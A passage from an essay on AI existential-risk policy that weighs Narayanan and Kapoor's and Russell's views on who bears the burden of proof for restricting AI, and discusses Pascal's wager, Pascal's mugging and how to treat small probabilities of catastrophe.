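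But the difficulty also applies to their own advice. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. In the readers' discussion on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is another reason they examine why estimates of the risk might be too high but not why they might be too low.

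Russell instead puts the burden of proof on developers, demanding that they prove a system safe before release, as drug companies must. Freedom is also a reason for this requirement, because a company that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.

Both demands are hard to meet if taken strictly. If no precedent, theory or record can support an estimate of the danger, only a disaster could provide the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor require to justify restrictions. Russell's requirement would for now amount to a ban, because developers have no agreed test for showing that a superintelligence is safe. He might well accept that, but it is a much larger demand than requiring a drug company to run a trial.

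It makes more sense to demand stronger proof for measures that are more burdensome and harder to undo. A worldwide ban on larger models needs far more justification than a duty to report serious incidents, which needs little. Narayanan and Kapoor partly follow this approach by favoring policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Better spam filters, for example, would clearly help if the risk is negligible but might do very little if it is high.

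### Small chances of vast losses

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite and what they give up by believing is finite. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in the claim that extinction is so bad that preventing even a minute chance of it should come before everything else. Bostrom makes this kind of argument with his calculation about 10¹⁶ future lives.

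There is a good case for taking small chances seriously. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, and no government would ignore an accident that killed 8,000. Small chances also add up. If developers ignored any risk of 1 in 10,000 or less, and released 10,000 systems that each carried an independent 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent.

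The objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is that a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, so the most extravagant story always takes priority. Bostrom himself has written about a mugger without a weapon who persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward later. Pascal hardly believes him, but the promised sum is so large that paying has the higher expected value. Tiny probabilities can also support opposite policies. Slowing AI down might prevent a takeover, or it might leave humanity without the one tool that could have stopped a pandemic. If nobody can say which probability is larger, multiplying both by trillions of lives doesn't show which policy is better.

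This is a strong reason not to set the world's priorities by a one-in-a-trillion danger, but it has much less force against the estimates people actually give. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 260, and a person would avoid a bridge with those odds of collapsing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that 0.38 percent may itself be a vast overestimate. It may be, but a number with no good basis could also be too low. Someone who can't choose between 0.01 percent and 10 percent, and gives them equal weight, gets an average of just over 5 percent. The equal weights are also a guess, but to get from "nobody knows" to "the chance is tiny", a skeptic needs a separate reason to think that at least one of the necessary steps is extremely unlikely.
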